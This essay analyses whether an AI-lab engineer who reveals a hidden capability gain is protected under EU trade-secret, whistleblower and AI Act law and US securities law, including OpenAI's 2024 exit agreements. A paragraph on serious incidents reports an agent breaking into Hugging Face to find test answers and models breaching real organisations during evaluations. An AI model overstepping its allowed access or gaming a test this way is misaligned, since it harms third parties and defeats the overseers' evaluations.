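### Telling a journalist when there is no misconduct

If lawful silence is not misconduct, the engineer can still invoke the free-expression exception in Article 5, which does not require the disclosure to reveal wrongdoing. Sandeen and Mylly think this leaves courts free to apply human rights law more or less directly. Recital 19 adds that the directive should not restrict investigative journalism or the protection of sources.

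This clearly helps the journalist but helps the engineer less. In the LuxLeaks case, Luxembourg's courts acquitted the journalist on the ground of responsible journalism but convicted the employee who had given him documents. The European Court of Human Rights expects employees to be loyal and discreet, and it held in *Halet* that public curiosity about a subject cannot by itself justify disclosing confidential information. The engineer's protection therefore depends on how the six criteria apply to a capability gain.

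The channel criterion is easier for the engineer to meet when the company has done nothing illegal. Managers are unlikely to act on a complaint about a lawful gain that they are proud of, so under *Halet* the engineer may go outside the company at once. Whether the engineer may go directly to the press is less clear. In *Halet*, the Luxembourg tax authorities had approved the tax arrangements themselves and were unlikely to object to them. A company would argue that officials responsible for AI have no such conflict of interest, and that the engineer should have tried them first. The engineer could answer that officials cannot act on a lawful gain, so only public debate could change anything.

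The public interest is harder to establish. The gain is a lawful fact about a private company, so it would probably fall into the weakest category, if it counts at all. The engineer could point to the court's statements that companies must accept scrutiny where the wider economic good is at stake and that information can matter to people in other countries. The reasoning about tax returns also helps, because anyone can understand that a company's researchers now work twice as fast, even though most people could not evaluate a training method. It would not matter much that other developers had already published similar figures, because *Halet* does not require information to be new.

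Disclosing a capability gain could cause more harm than the disclosure in *Halet*. The Luxembourg appeal court had found that the tax returns were not PwC's commercial secrets, so the Grand Chamber never had to weigh the loss of a trade secret. Here, the developer's main complaint would be that its competitors had learned something valuable. The engineer could reply that the size of the gain is worth far less than the method, which remains secret.

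The Grand Chamber now requires courts to count harm to the public as well as to the employer, which could also work against the engineer. News that one laboratory had doubled its research speed might push others to spend more and take fewer precautions, and the company could argue that publication had made the danger worse. That argument also matters outside the lawsuit to an engineer who wants to slow AI development, because publication could speed it up.

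The European Court of Human Rights also decides a different question from a national judge applying Article 5. It asks whether a particular penalty was excessive, so it could object to a conviction or ruinous damages while accepting a modest award. Under Article 5, the judge must either dismiss the company's claim or let it proceed. A national judge might therefore rely on *Halet* to reduce what the engineer owes but still find that the exception does not apply.

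The Directive gives the engineer in version 1 a real argument for going to a journalist, which English and US law do not, but the engineer would more likely lose than win.

### The example engineer under the directive

These estimates are for an engineer who takes only the evidence needed to support the disclosure. In the second column, silence alone does not count as misconduct.

| | Revealing misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity | Free expression, in light of *Halet* |
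|---|---|---|
| **Version 1** (silence, no law broken), to a regulator | Unlikely without something more than silence | Arguable, since the company suffers little harm |
| **Version 1**, to a journalist | Unlikely without something more than silence | Possible, but more likely to fail |
| **Version 2** (false statement or missing report), to a regulator | Strong | Strong |
| **Version 2**, to a journalist | Probable | Probable if internal or official channels would not have worked |
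| **Version 3** (no law broken, reasonable belief in danger), to a regulator | Probable | Probable |
| **Version 3**, to a journalist | Arguable | Arguable, and better after a warning that others ignored |

In version 2 there is illegal activity to reveal, so the main question is whether the engineer may go to the press. Hoeren reads Article 5 as allowing this without first trying to solve the problem inside the company. *Guja* normally requires that step, but human rights law sets a minimum, and the directive can give more protection. A cautious engineer would still try an official channel first, particularly in Finland, where a court may ask whether publication was necessary. The EU's separate Whistleblower Directive also makes some trade secret disclosures lawful if the person meets its conditions.

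Version 3 resembles *Heinisch*. The nurse had to show only that understaffing exposed vulnerable people to serious shortcomings in care, not that it was a crime. An engineer who knows that too few people are checking what thousands of AI agents do could make much the same complaint. Running a dangerous system carelessly is also a more natural example of misconduct than keeping quiet about a good one. But managers could fix this problem by hiring more reviewers or restricting the model, so the engineer would have less excuse for bypassing them. If they refused, or if the danger were too urgent to wait, the case for going to a journalist would be much stronger.

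Sandeen and Mylly concluded in 2020 that EU law gives the public broader access to information than US law, partly because US trade secret statutes do not mention free expression. *Halet* has since widened this difference. Their claim that the European rules also give whistleblowers more security and clarity is harder to accept. In version 2, a European who reports in confidence to an official will probably win, but may first have to prove misconduct and purpose in court, whereas an American can be fairly sure of immunity before reporting. The European rules are better for the engineer in versions 1 and 3, which the US immunity does not cover.

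## The EU Whistleblower Directive and the AI Act

A European engineer who relies on Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive may have to convince a judge that the company's conduct was misconduct. The EU's Whistleblower Directive also protects an engineer who had reasonable grounds to believe that the company had breached certain EU laws and who reported it through the right channel. The company then cannot hold the engineer liable for disclosing trade secrets or breaching a contract by making the report. Since August 2026, the laws covered by the directive have included the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. But it is unsettled how far the AI Act applies to a model that its developer uses only internally, and few of its duties concern capability gains as such.

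### Who can report, and what they can report

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) protects people who learned of a breach through their work, including employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees, volunteers, and people who work for a contractor or supplier. It also covers former staff and job applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment. An outside evaluator who tests an unreleased model therefore has the same protection as the engineer who trained it. The ban on retaliation also covers the reporting person's colleagues and relatives, and anyone who helped with the report.

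The report must concern a breach of EU law in one of the areas the directive lists, such as financial services, product safety, consumer protection or network security, though member states may add other areas. A breach can be an unlawful act or omission, or conduct that defeats the object or purpose of the rules. The engineer can report reasonable suspicions, breaches that are very likely to happen, and attempts to conceal a breach. Danger alone is not on the list, so an engineer who fears an accident has to link the danger to a suspected breach of a rule.

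At the time of the report, the engineer needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and that it fell within the directive's scope. This test is more forgiving than the "every reason to believe" test in the preamble to the Trade Secrets Directive. If a rule is unclear, an engineer who adopts a defensible reading probably has reasonable grounds, even if a court later prefers another. None of the conditions concerns motive, so resentment of the company would not matter. Knowingly reporting false information carries penalties.

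The directive does not override the rules on classified information or legal professional privilege. The privilege rules could surprise an engineer, because the best evidence that a company knew it was breaking the AI Act might be a memo from its own lawyers, which the engineer should not pass on.

### Internal, external and public reports

Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel. Member states must encourage people to use it first where it would work and the person reporting sees no risk of retaliation, but the engineer may go straight to an authority. The company or authority must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, though an authority can take up to six months in justified cases. Reports to EU bodies count as external reports, so the engineer can go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission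 that supervises general-purpose AI models.

Going public is harder. Under Article 15, the engineer keeps the directive's protection only if one of these conditions holds:

- The engineer has already reported to an authority, directly or after an internal report, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
- The engineer reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for instance because it risks irreversible damage.
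- The engineer reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation, or would be unlikely to work because, say, someone may destroy the evidence or the authority is itself involved.

National law can make public disclosure harder still. According to a guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu, member states have implemented this route differently, often with restrictions that make it a last resort. But Article 15 does not affect national rules that specifically protect people who go directly to the press.

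### What happens to the trade secret claim

Article 21(7) makes a report or public disclosure that includes a trade secret lawful under Article 3(2) of the Trade Secrets Directive, provided it meets the Whistleblower Directive's conditions. Article 3(2) permits disclosures that EU or national law allows. Because there is no misappropriation to excuse, the engineer does not need Article 5 or its test of the general public interest. The engineer can also cite the report to have the lawsuit dismissed.

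The other parts of Article 21 fill gaps in English and US law described in earlier sections. A qualifying report does not breach any restriction on disclosure, and Article 24 prevents an employer from contracting out of this. The company therefore has no second claim under the confidentiality agreement, although it might have one in the United States. The engineer is also not liable for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime, such as hacking. If the company later dismisses the engineer, it must prove that it had justified grounds unconnected with the report.

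The protection covers only what the engineer reasonably believed was necessary to reveal the breach. Evidence that a model exists and has not gone through a safety assessment would usually meet this test. The training method usually would not, and the exact size of the capability gain might not either if the breach had nothing to do with it. Reporting to an authority does the company little harm in any case, because officials may not use or disclose a trade secret beyond what they need to follow up the report.

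### Article 87 and the AI Office's channel

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, is a single sentence that applies the Whistleblower Directive to the reporting of infringements of the Act and the protection of people who report them. The word "infringements" may be narrower than the directive's own definition of a breach. For example, a developer that keeps a model internal purely to avoid the duties that come with release arguably defeats the purpose of the AI Act without infringing it. An engineer who reported this could plausibly argue that Article 87 brings in the whole directive, including its definitions, while the company could plausibly answer that it mentions only infringements.

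Directives also take effect mainly through national statutes. If a country's whistleblower law lists the EU acts it covers but does not yet include the AI Act, the engineer might have to persuade a court to read Article 87 into that law.

The protection began on 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general date of application. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had entered into force a week earlier. It does not seem to have affected this protection. The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) restates 2 August 2026 as the general date and never mentions Article 87 or whistleblowing. The delays it describes are mainly to the rules for high-risk AI systems and, for four months, to the marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market. The Omnibus did make it clearer where an engineer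 should report. The Commission already had sole authority over general-purpose models, and the AI Office now also has sole authority over most AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, including the developer's own use of them.

The AI Office opened its whistleblower channel in November 2025, nine months before the protection began. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* notes that during that period the directive did not automatically protect people who reported infringements of the AI Act, and they had to rely mainly on confidentiality. A report that also concerned product safety or another listed area might already have qualified for protection.

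The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports and supporting documents in any EU language, and officials can ask the whistleblower follow-up questions through its inbox. The AI Office promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days and to say within fourteen whether it has authority over the matter. The Commission's page does not list how many people have used the tool.

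The engineer should avoid using the AI Office's separate complaints tool by mistake. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), that tool is not anonymous and does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, which are the most relevant to a capability gain.

Anyone with a professional connection to a model provider may use the whistleblower tool, and the Commission states no limit on where they live. But the guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu says that legal protection depends on whether EU law governs the working relationship. An engineer in San Francisco who used the tool would probably not be protected, and would not have the US immunity either, because it does not cover reports to foreign officials. Since most of the leading developers are American, most of the people who would know about a large capability gain would probably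 have neither protection.

### Does the AI Act cover a model used only internally?

The AI Act does not clearly state whether it covers a model that its developer uses only internally. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a chapter for a legal commentary, is the most thorough treatment of the question. It describes the question as open but leans towards the view that the Act covers such models.

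The case against coverage starts with Article 2(1), which applies the Act to AI *systems* that a provider places on the market or puts into service, but to general-purpose *models* only when a provider places them on the market. In ordinary language, a company that keeps a model to itself has not placed it on the market. Article 3(63) also excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before their release from the definition of a general-purpose model. Read literally, this exclusion covers the example engineer's model, which researchers use every day for such work.

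The case for coverage depends on the difference between a model and a system. A model becomes a system when its developer connects it to other components, such as an interface, tools and permissions to act. A model needs these to do much research, so one that has doubled the researchers' speed is almost certainly part of a system. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's "own use in the Union". Under recital 97, in the Act's preamble, a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. On this reading, a developer that gives its European staff an internal research agent has placed the underlying model on the market without selling it to anyone.

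Pistillo adds that the narrow reading would have the odd result that the Act would cover an internal system built on a weak, specialised model but not one built on the developer's most powerful model. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market.

But a recital can only help to interpret an article and cannot contradict it. Pistillo relies on that rule to discount a different recital, which would have widened an exemption, and a company could use the same rule to discount recital 97. The company could also cite recital 97's statement that the duties should not apply to a provider's own model if the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and that do not affect people's rights.

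Much therefore depends on whether building the next commercial model is "essential" to the business of selling models. The company would say that its researchers could do the same work without the model, only more slowly, while the engineer would say that a company can't call a model inessential when its research depends on it every day. The engineer's answer seems slightly better to me, and it gets stronger as the model takes over more of the work.

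Two research exemptions could still help the company. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes into service. This would cover the model's training and early testing but probably not months of daily use. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company developed and put into service for the *sole* purpose of scientific research and development. Recital 25 contrasts this with product-oriented research, but the Act defines neither term.

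To separate scientific from product-oriented research, Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance per year. By analogy, training a small model to study deception would be scientific, and making training hardware run more efficiently would be product-oriented. The analogy has limits, as Pistillo acknowledges, because some pure science is done on an enormous scale, and EU data protection law treats even privately funded technological development as scientific research. Still, a commercial developer would struggle to show that it had no product in mind when it built a model that speeds up all of its research.

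Location also matters. If only staff in California use the model, and nobody uses its output in the EU, the Act doesn't cover it even on the broad reading. The example engineer works in the EU, so the company probably can't make this argument if the engineer's colleagues use the model.

### Which duties a hidden gain could breach

Even if the Act covers the model, the engineer must still point to a duty that the company has broken. No provision requires a developer to announce how much faster its research has become.

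The AI Act's duty to notify comes closest to requiring disclosure of the speedup. Under Article 52, a provider must tell the Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model meets the test for systemic risk, or once the provider knows that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets the test if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state AI laws. Because developers plan their computing budgets in advance, they will often know before training ends that a model will pass this threshold. This suggests that the duty can arise before release, although a company could argue that it does so only for models the company intends to release. But the provider has to disclose only that the model exists and meets the test, so it could comply without mentioning the speedup.

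Article 55 requires providers of these models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including risks from a model's development and use. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks the Commission has in mind. A capability gain is evidence of risk. A company that doubled its research speed with a new model covered by the Act would probably be in breach if it never assessed what the model might do, or relied on an assessment of a weaker one. It would not be in breach if it assessed the risk properly but did not disclose the gain.

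If the company intends to release the model eventually, the engineer may not need the broad reading. Pistillo treats the duties that apply to a covered model before its release as a separate matter, and cites Article 55 as an example. A developer that plans to sell the model next year can hardly claim that the risks of developing it don't concern anyone else until then. But this argument depends on the company's plans, which can change and which the engineer may not know.

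Providers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. A serious incident must involve certain kinds of actual harm, such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so a capability gain alone does not qualify. Internal use of a model could still cause such an incident. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a test. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. If a company hid a comparable event and the harm was serious enough, an engineer who reported it could reveal the capability gain as part of explaining what happened.

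The most specific rules about AI research are in the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which providers can use to show compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed.

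That chapter names the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Signatories must send the AI Office a report on each covered model. Pistillo notes that the report must describe how the developer has used the model, including to develop other models, and how it plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. A company using a secret internal model to improve a public one would therefore have to mention this in its report on the public model, even on the narrow reading of the Act. The description only has to be high-level, though, and would not have to include how much the internal model sped up the work.

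Breaching the Code does not automatically infringe the AI Act. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus says that codes of practice have limited legal effect. A report that left out the internal model would still be good evidence that the company had not properly assessed its risks, and an engineer could present it that way.

The AI Office can also create a duty by requesting information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the first formal requests to model providers, sent in late August 2026. The safety requests covered topics such as security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market. A provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. If the AI Office later asked how far AI had accelerated a developer's research, a misleading answer would be an infringement that the engineer could report,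 even if keeping the information secret had been lawful before. This may be the simplest way for the Commission to extend whistleblower protection to capability gains, since it would not require new legislation, although a developer might dispute the Commission's right to ask about models outside the Act.

### The example engineer under these laws

These estimates assume that the engineer discloses only what is needed to show the breach.

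| | Protection under the directive | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1** (silence, no law broken), to a regulator | Unlikely | A reasonable belief that the silence infringes EU law |
| **Version 1**, to a journalist | Very unlikely | The same belief, plus a condition in Article 15 |
| **Version 2** (false statement or missing report), to a regulator | Strong | Whether the directive covers the law in question |
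| **Version 2**, to a journalist | Possible | Usually, an earlier report that led to no appropriate action |
| **Version 3** (no law broken, reasonable belief in danger), to a regulator | Probable | A reasonable belief that the company has neglected a systemic risk |
| **Version 3**, to a journalist | Possible | Whether the danger is imminent or manifest |

In version 2, whether the Whistleblower Directive protects the engineer depends more on which law was broken than on how serious the lie was. A false statement to investors may breach EU financial law, which the directive covered before the AI Act existed. Failing to notify the Commission of a model would infringe the AI Act if the Act applied. A false claim in a newspaper interview might breach neither, and the engineer would then have to rely on Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive.

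The engineer in Version 3 has a stronger claim to protection than the description "no law broken" suggests, because they do not have to be right about the law. Someone who has seen the monitoring system miss something serious, and who knows that the company carried on without reassessing the model, has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of Article 55. If a court later adopted the narrow reading and held that the Act never applied to the model, the engineer should still be protected, because the broad reading was reasonable when they made the report.

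The uncertainty is less helpful to an engineer who wants to go to the press. If the AI Office replies that it has no authority over internal models, the engineer could argue that an official report would not work, which is one of the conditions for going public. But the same reply would weaken the engineer's reasonable grounds for believing there was an infringement. The engineer would be in a stronger position if the AI Office accepted that it had authority and then did nothing. Waiting for that could take three to six months, by which time a company whose research had doubled in speed might have moved on to another model. The engineer can go public without waiting if the danger is serious enough, and an unmonitored system with wide access to the company's computers is more likely to meet that test than a fast but well-supervised research programme.

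The directive gives little protection to an engineer in version 1 who knows that the company has met its duties but thinks the public should be told. The engineer has no breach to report, and Article 87 does not create one. The engineer could rely only on the free-expression argument under Article 5 and *Halet*, which would more likely fail than succeed.

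## OpenAI's exit agreements and the securities-law route

In the EU, an employer cannot use a contract to take away the right to make a qualifying report. US federal law has a similar but narrower rule for reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about possible breaches of securities law. AI developers had little reason to think about this rule until 2024, when the terms OpenAI offered departing staff became public.

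### The 2024 exit agreements

OpenAI asked people who left to sign an agreement never to criticise the company and never to reveal that the agreement existed. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, broke the story in May 2024. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, she wrote that anyone who refused to sign, or signed and broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many people that was probably worth millions of dollars. According to Business Insider, the wording had been standard since 2019, and some people had only seven days to sign.

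Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, refused to sign. The equity he stood to lose made up 85% of his family's net worth, according to *OpenAI exodus*.

OpenAI backed down within a week of the first report. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes a statement from its chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI then released most former employees from the ban on criticism and promised not to cancel vested equity, whether or not they had signed.

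OpenAI's retreat on non-disparagement did not release former employees from their duty of confidentiality. Kokotajlo, who had avoided the non-disparagement agreement, still had to keep the company's secrets. A former employee could now call OpenAI reckless in a newspaper, but could not support the claim by revealing what its unreleased models could do.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Time reported that eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and that six of the thirteen stayed anonymous. They wrote that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' capabilities that outsiders don't, and have only weak obligations to tell governments. They also wrote, in a passage quoted by Quartz, that confidentiality agreements stopped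 staff from raising concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections did not solve the problem because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet regulated.

The letter asked companies to accept four principles:

- They would not enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, or take away vested equity in retaliation for it.
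- They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- They would let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as trade secrets were appropriately protected.
- They would not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The argument about illegality was right about the main US federal protections but less true of Britain, where the whistleblowing statute also covers danger.

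The signatories also asked for less than their critics sometimes supposed. Under the third principle, the example engineer could warn the public about a capability gain in general terms but perhaps not reveal its size. Only the fourth would let the engineer publish the figure, and only after a confidential process had failed. The principles were requests to companies, so a company that ignored them broke no law.

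### The complaint to the SEC

Later that summer, news emerged that anonymous whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. Their letter of 1 July to the SEC's chair asked the agency to enforce its rules against contracts that discourage people from approaching regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had banned disparagement without exempting reports to the SEC, required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them waive the rewards Congress created for whistleblowers.

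OpenAI had already changed some of its terms by then. But the whistleblowers pointed out that the SEC had penalised the engineering company KBR in 2015 even though KBR had agreed to fix its wording. The SEC did not know of anyone KBR's wording had silenced.

Senator Grassley (2024), who co-wrote the trade secret immunity, told Altman in August that he was concerned the agreements might be stifling protected disclosures. ThePrint reported that the SEC would not say whether it had received a complaint, and no public enforcement action against OpenAI appears to have followed. The episode led OpenAI to change its contracts but did not produce a ruling on whether the old ones were lawful.

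### What the policies allow in 2026

OpenAI first published its internal whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and replaced it in January 2026. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists "emerging risk from new model capabilities" as an example of a safety concern, so a capability gain can count as one. Under the policy, staff are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority", such as the SEC, Congress or the California Attorney General, and need not tell the company first. However, the policy treats leaking to the media as misconduct, as well as taking documents outside the company's systems "unless protected by law".

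This could help an engineer who reports a lawful capability gain to officials. A company that tells its staff they are always free to report safety concerns to the authorities has arguably consented to such reports, and disclosure with consent is not misappropriation. But in the post announcing the policy, OpenAI (2026) said that current and former staff still may not reveal trade secrets, except in protected disclosures. The company could argue that it consented only to reports the law already protects. A judge might still hesitate to punish an engineer who relied on the broader promise.

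The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, had criticised the earlier version of OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version fully or partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations and was the most comprehensive from any leading developer. But it found nothing that clearly made OpenAI's promise not to retaliate enforceable beyond what statutes already require. Most US employment contracts let the employer dismiss staff at will, which may override such a promise.

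Other developers had published less. Anthropic renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), and later published a policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework. As of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs. xAI did say that staff could tell government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety", according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), but few capability gains would meet that description.

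Voluntary policies may also be a poor guide to what companies would accept as law. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against bills containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

### Three federal protections

Securities law gives the engineer firmer rights than these policies do, through one SEC rule and two statutes.

Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule fills the main gap in the trade secret immunity, which does not mention contracts. It also covers private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, for making departing staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards. Only the SEC can penalise a company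 for breaking the rule, but an engineer facing a contract claim could cite the rule as a reason not to enforce the agreement.

Under the **Dodd-Frank Act of 2010**, a whistleblower whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. A whistleblower who suffers retaliation can sue for reinstatement and double back pay. These rights also apply at private companies, but only to whistleblowers who have reported to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that an executive dismissed after complaining only to senior management was not a whistleblower under the Act.

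The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who complain internally or report to federal agencies or members of Congress. The employee must reasonably believe that the conduct involves certain kinds of fraud or a breach of an SEC rule, and normally has 180 days after the retaliation to file a complaint with the Department of Labor. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the employee need not prove the employer meant to retaliate, only that the report contributed to the firing or other adverse action. But this protection mainly covers employees of companies that have registered securities or must file reports with the SEC, and employees of those companies' subsidiaries and contractors. A separate section applies to any company and makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to retaliate against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful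 information about a federal offence.

An engineer at a private developer who reports only to a manager therefore has no civil protection under either statute. AIWI cites research that internal whistleblowers bring over 90% of corporate retaliation cases, but most people report internally first, so the figure does not prove that internal reports are more dangerous. *Digital Realty* is a better reason for caution about reporting only internally. An engineer at a private company who suspects securities fraud should see an attorney and report to the SEC in writing before telling management, or at the same time. To claim a reward anonymously, the engineer can file through the attorney.

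All three protections depend on a possible *securities* violation. The engineer does not have to prove one, but must reasonably believe that investors may have been misled or that the company has broken some other securities rule.

### When hiding a capability gain is securities fraud

Rule 10b-5(b), part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, prohibits false statements of material fact and omissions of material fact that make the speaker's other statements misleading. A fact is *material* if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A doubling of research speed would probably be material at a company whose value depends on its next model. A developer that had sued an engineer for revealing a very valuable secret would also have difficulty arguing that the secret was unimportant to investors.

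In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court considered whether a company's silence can be securities fraud. A Macquarie subsidiary stored a heavy, high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016 an international body adopted a limit on sulphur in shipping fuel that was due to take effect in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its filings. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for the oil had declined, and its share price fell by about 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that SEC rules had required Macquarie to disclose the threat to its business as a known trend, so its silence was fraud.

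The Court ruled unanimously that a pure omission is not actionable under Rule 10b-5(b), even if another rule required disclosure. The rule still covers *half-truths*, which are true statements that mislead because of what they leave out. The Court gave the example of a child who has eaten a whole cake and tells his parents he had dessert.

A developer that says nothing about its internal models therefore does not breach Rule 10b-5(b), however large the gain, but one that tells investors only part of the truth may. The clearest half-truth would be to say that its best model is the one on sale, adding only that it "continues to do research", when it has a stronger model internally. Another would be to describe something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In a 2021 case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue because the company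 had allegedly warned that privacy problems *could* arise after it had already found one. A developer that warned investors its models might one day escape effective oversight could face a similar claim if its monitors had already missed something serious.

Figures that go out of date are harder to classify. Suppose a company truthfully reports in September that AI does a quarter of its research, and the share doubles by December. Courts disagree about whether a company has a duty to update a statement that was accurate when made. This gives developers an unfortunate incentive to publish nothing, which is safer under *Macquarie* than publishing regular figures that investors and employees can compare with the facts.

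That safety has two limits. *Macquarie* concerned only private lawsuits under one paragraph of one rule, and the SEC can still act against a company that leaves required information out of its filings. The Court also noted that Congress lets investors sue if a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, left out a material fact that the rules required it to contain. For a whistleblower, what matters is whether there may be a violation, even if no shareholder could win damages for it.

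Second, silence can be illegal when the company or its insiders trade. *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968) is probably the closest precedent for a hidden capability gain. A mining company found an exceptionally rich ore body in Ontario and kept quiet for months while it bought the surrounding land. The appeals court accepted that the company had a legitimate reason for secrecy, but held that insiders who bought its shares in the meantime had broken the law. When rumours spread, the company issued a press release that played them down. The court held that such a statement could break the law if it misled investors, even if the company itself had not traded.

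The same principle applies to private companies. In 2011 the SEC sued Stiefel Laboratories, a family-controlled maker of skin products, alleging that it had bought back shares from employees at low prices while hiding much higher outside valuations. An AI developer that bought back staff shares while concealing a large capability gain could face a similar claim. News of a capability gain usually raises the share price, so concealing one is more likely to hurt people who sell shares than people who buy them. Those sellers may include the engineer's colleagues.

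### Which developers owe investors disclosure

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were already listed on US exchanges before 2026. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, listed in June at a valuation of about $1.8 trillion, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026).

Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October. CIOL's *Anthropic Prices IPO at $83 Ahead of Nasdaq Debut* (2026) reported that the SEC declared it effective on 18 November, with trading due to begin the next day. From the effective date, the company had to file reports with the SEC, so Sarbanes-Oxley covered its staff.

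According to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026), OpenAI submitted a confidential draft registration statement in June 2026, but Altman ruled out a listing that year, and the finance chief told staff that the company would be public in 2027. A confidential draft probably does not bring a company within Sarbanes-Oxley, so until OpenAI's registration takes effect, its staff must rely mainly on Dodd-Frank and Rule 21F-17.

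A listed company must file annual and quarterly reports and announce certain events, such as major acquisitions, within days. The list of events does not mention capability gains. The closest rule is Item 303 of the SEC's Regulation S-K, which was at issue in *Macquarie*. It requires management to discuss known trends that are reasonably likely to materially affect revenue or income. A model that doubles the speed of research might be such a trend if the company expects it to cut costs or bring forward a major product. Management could argue that the effect on revenue is still too uncertain.

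Two other rules could require a listed developer to disclose information it could otherwise lawfully withhold. Under Regulation FD, a listed company that gives material information to selected investors must also give it to the public, so a developer could not privately reassure a large shareholder by describing its internal model. Nasdaq requires its listed companies to announce material information promptly, but allows them to delay if they can keep the information confidential and disclosure would harm their legitimate objectives. An AI developer would almost certainly rely on that exception. Breaching an exchange's rules also does not automatically violate federal securities law.

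Registration statements also matter because they contain many claims an insider can check. According to Engadget's *Anthropic files to go public* (2026), Anthropic's describes the risks of misuse, loss of control, authoritarian abuse and economic disruption, and predicts that AI able to exceed top human experts will "become widely available within a few years". If a different developer made the same prediction while its staff already used such a model every day, an engineer there could reasonably ask whether investors would be misled. The answer would depend on the rest of the document, since a prediction of wide availability does not rule out one company already having the technology.

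### The example engineer under securities law

The table covers only the protections in this section. In it, the regulator is the SEC, and the engineer describes the capability gain without taking documents.

| | At a private developer | At a listed developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1** (silence, no law broken), to the SEC | Unlikely | Unlikely, but there are more duties to check |
| **Version 1**, to a journalist | None | None |
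| **Version 2** (false statement or missing report), to the SEC | Strong if the statement misled investors | Strong if it misled investors or broke a filing rule |
| **Version 2**, to a journalist | None | None |
| **Version 3** (no law broken, reasonable belief in danger), to the SEC | Only if the company may have misled investors about the danger | The same, but the company's filings give more to compare |
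| **Version 3**, to a journalist | None | None |

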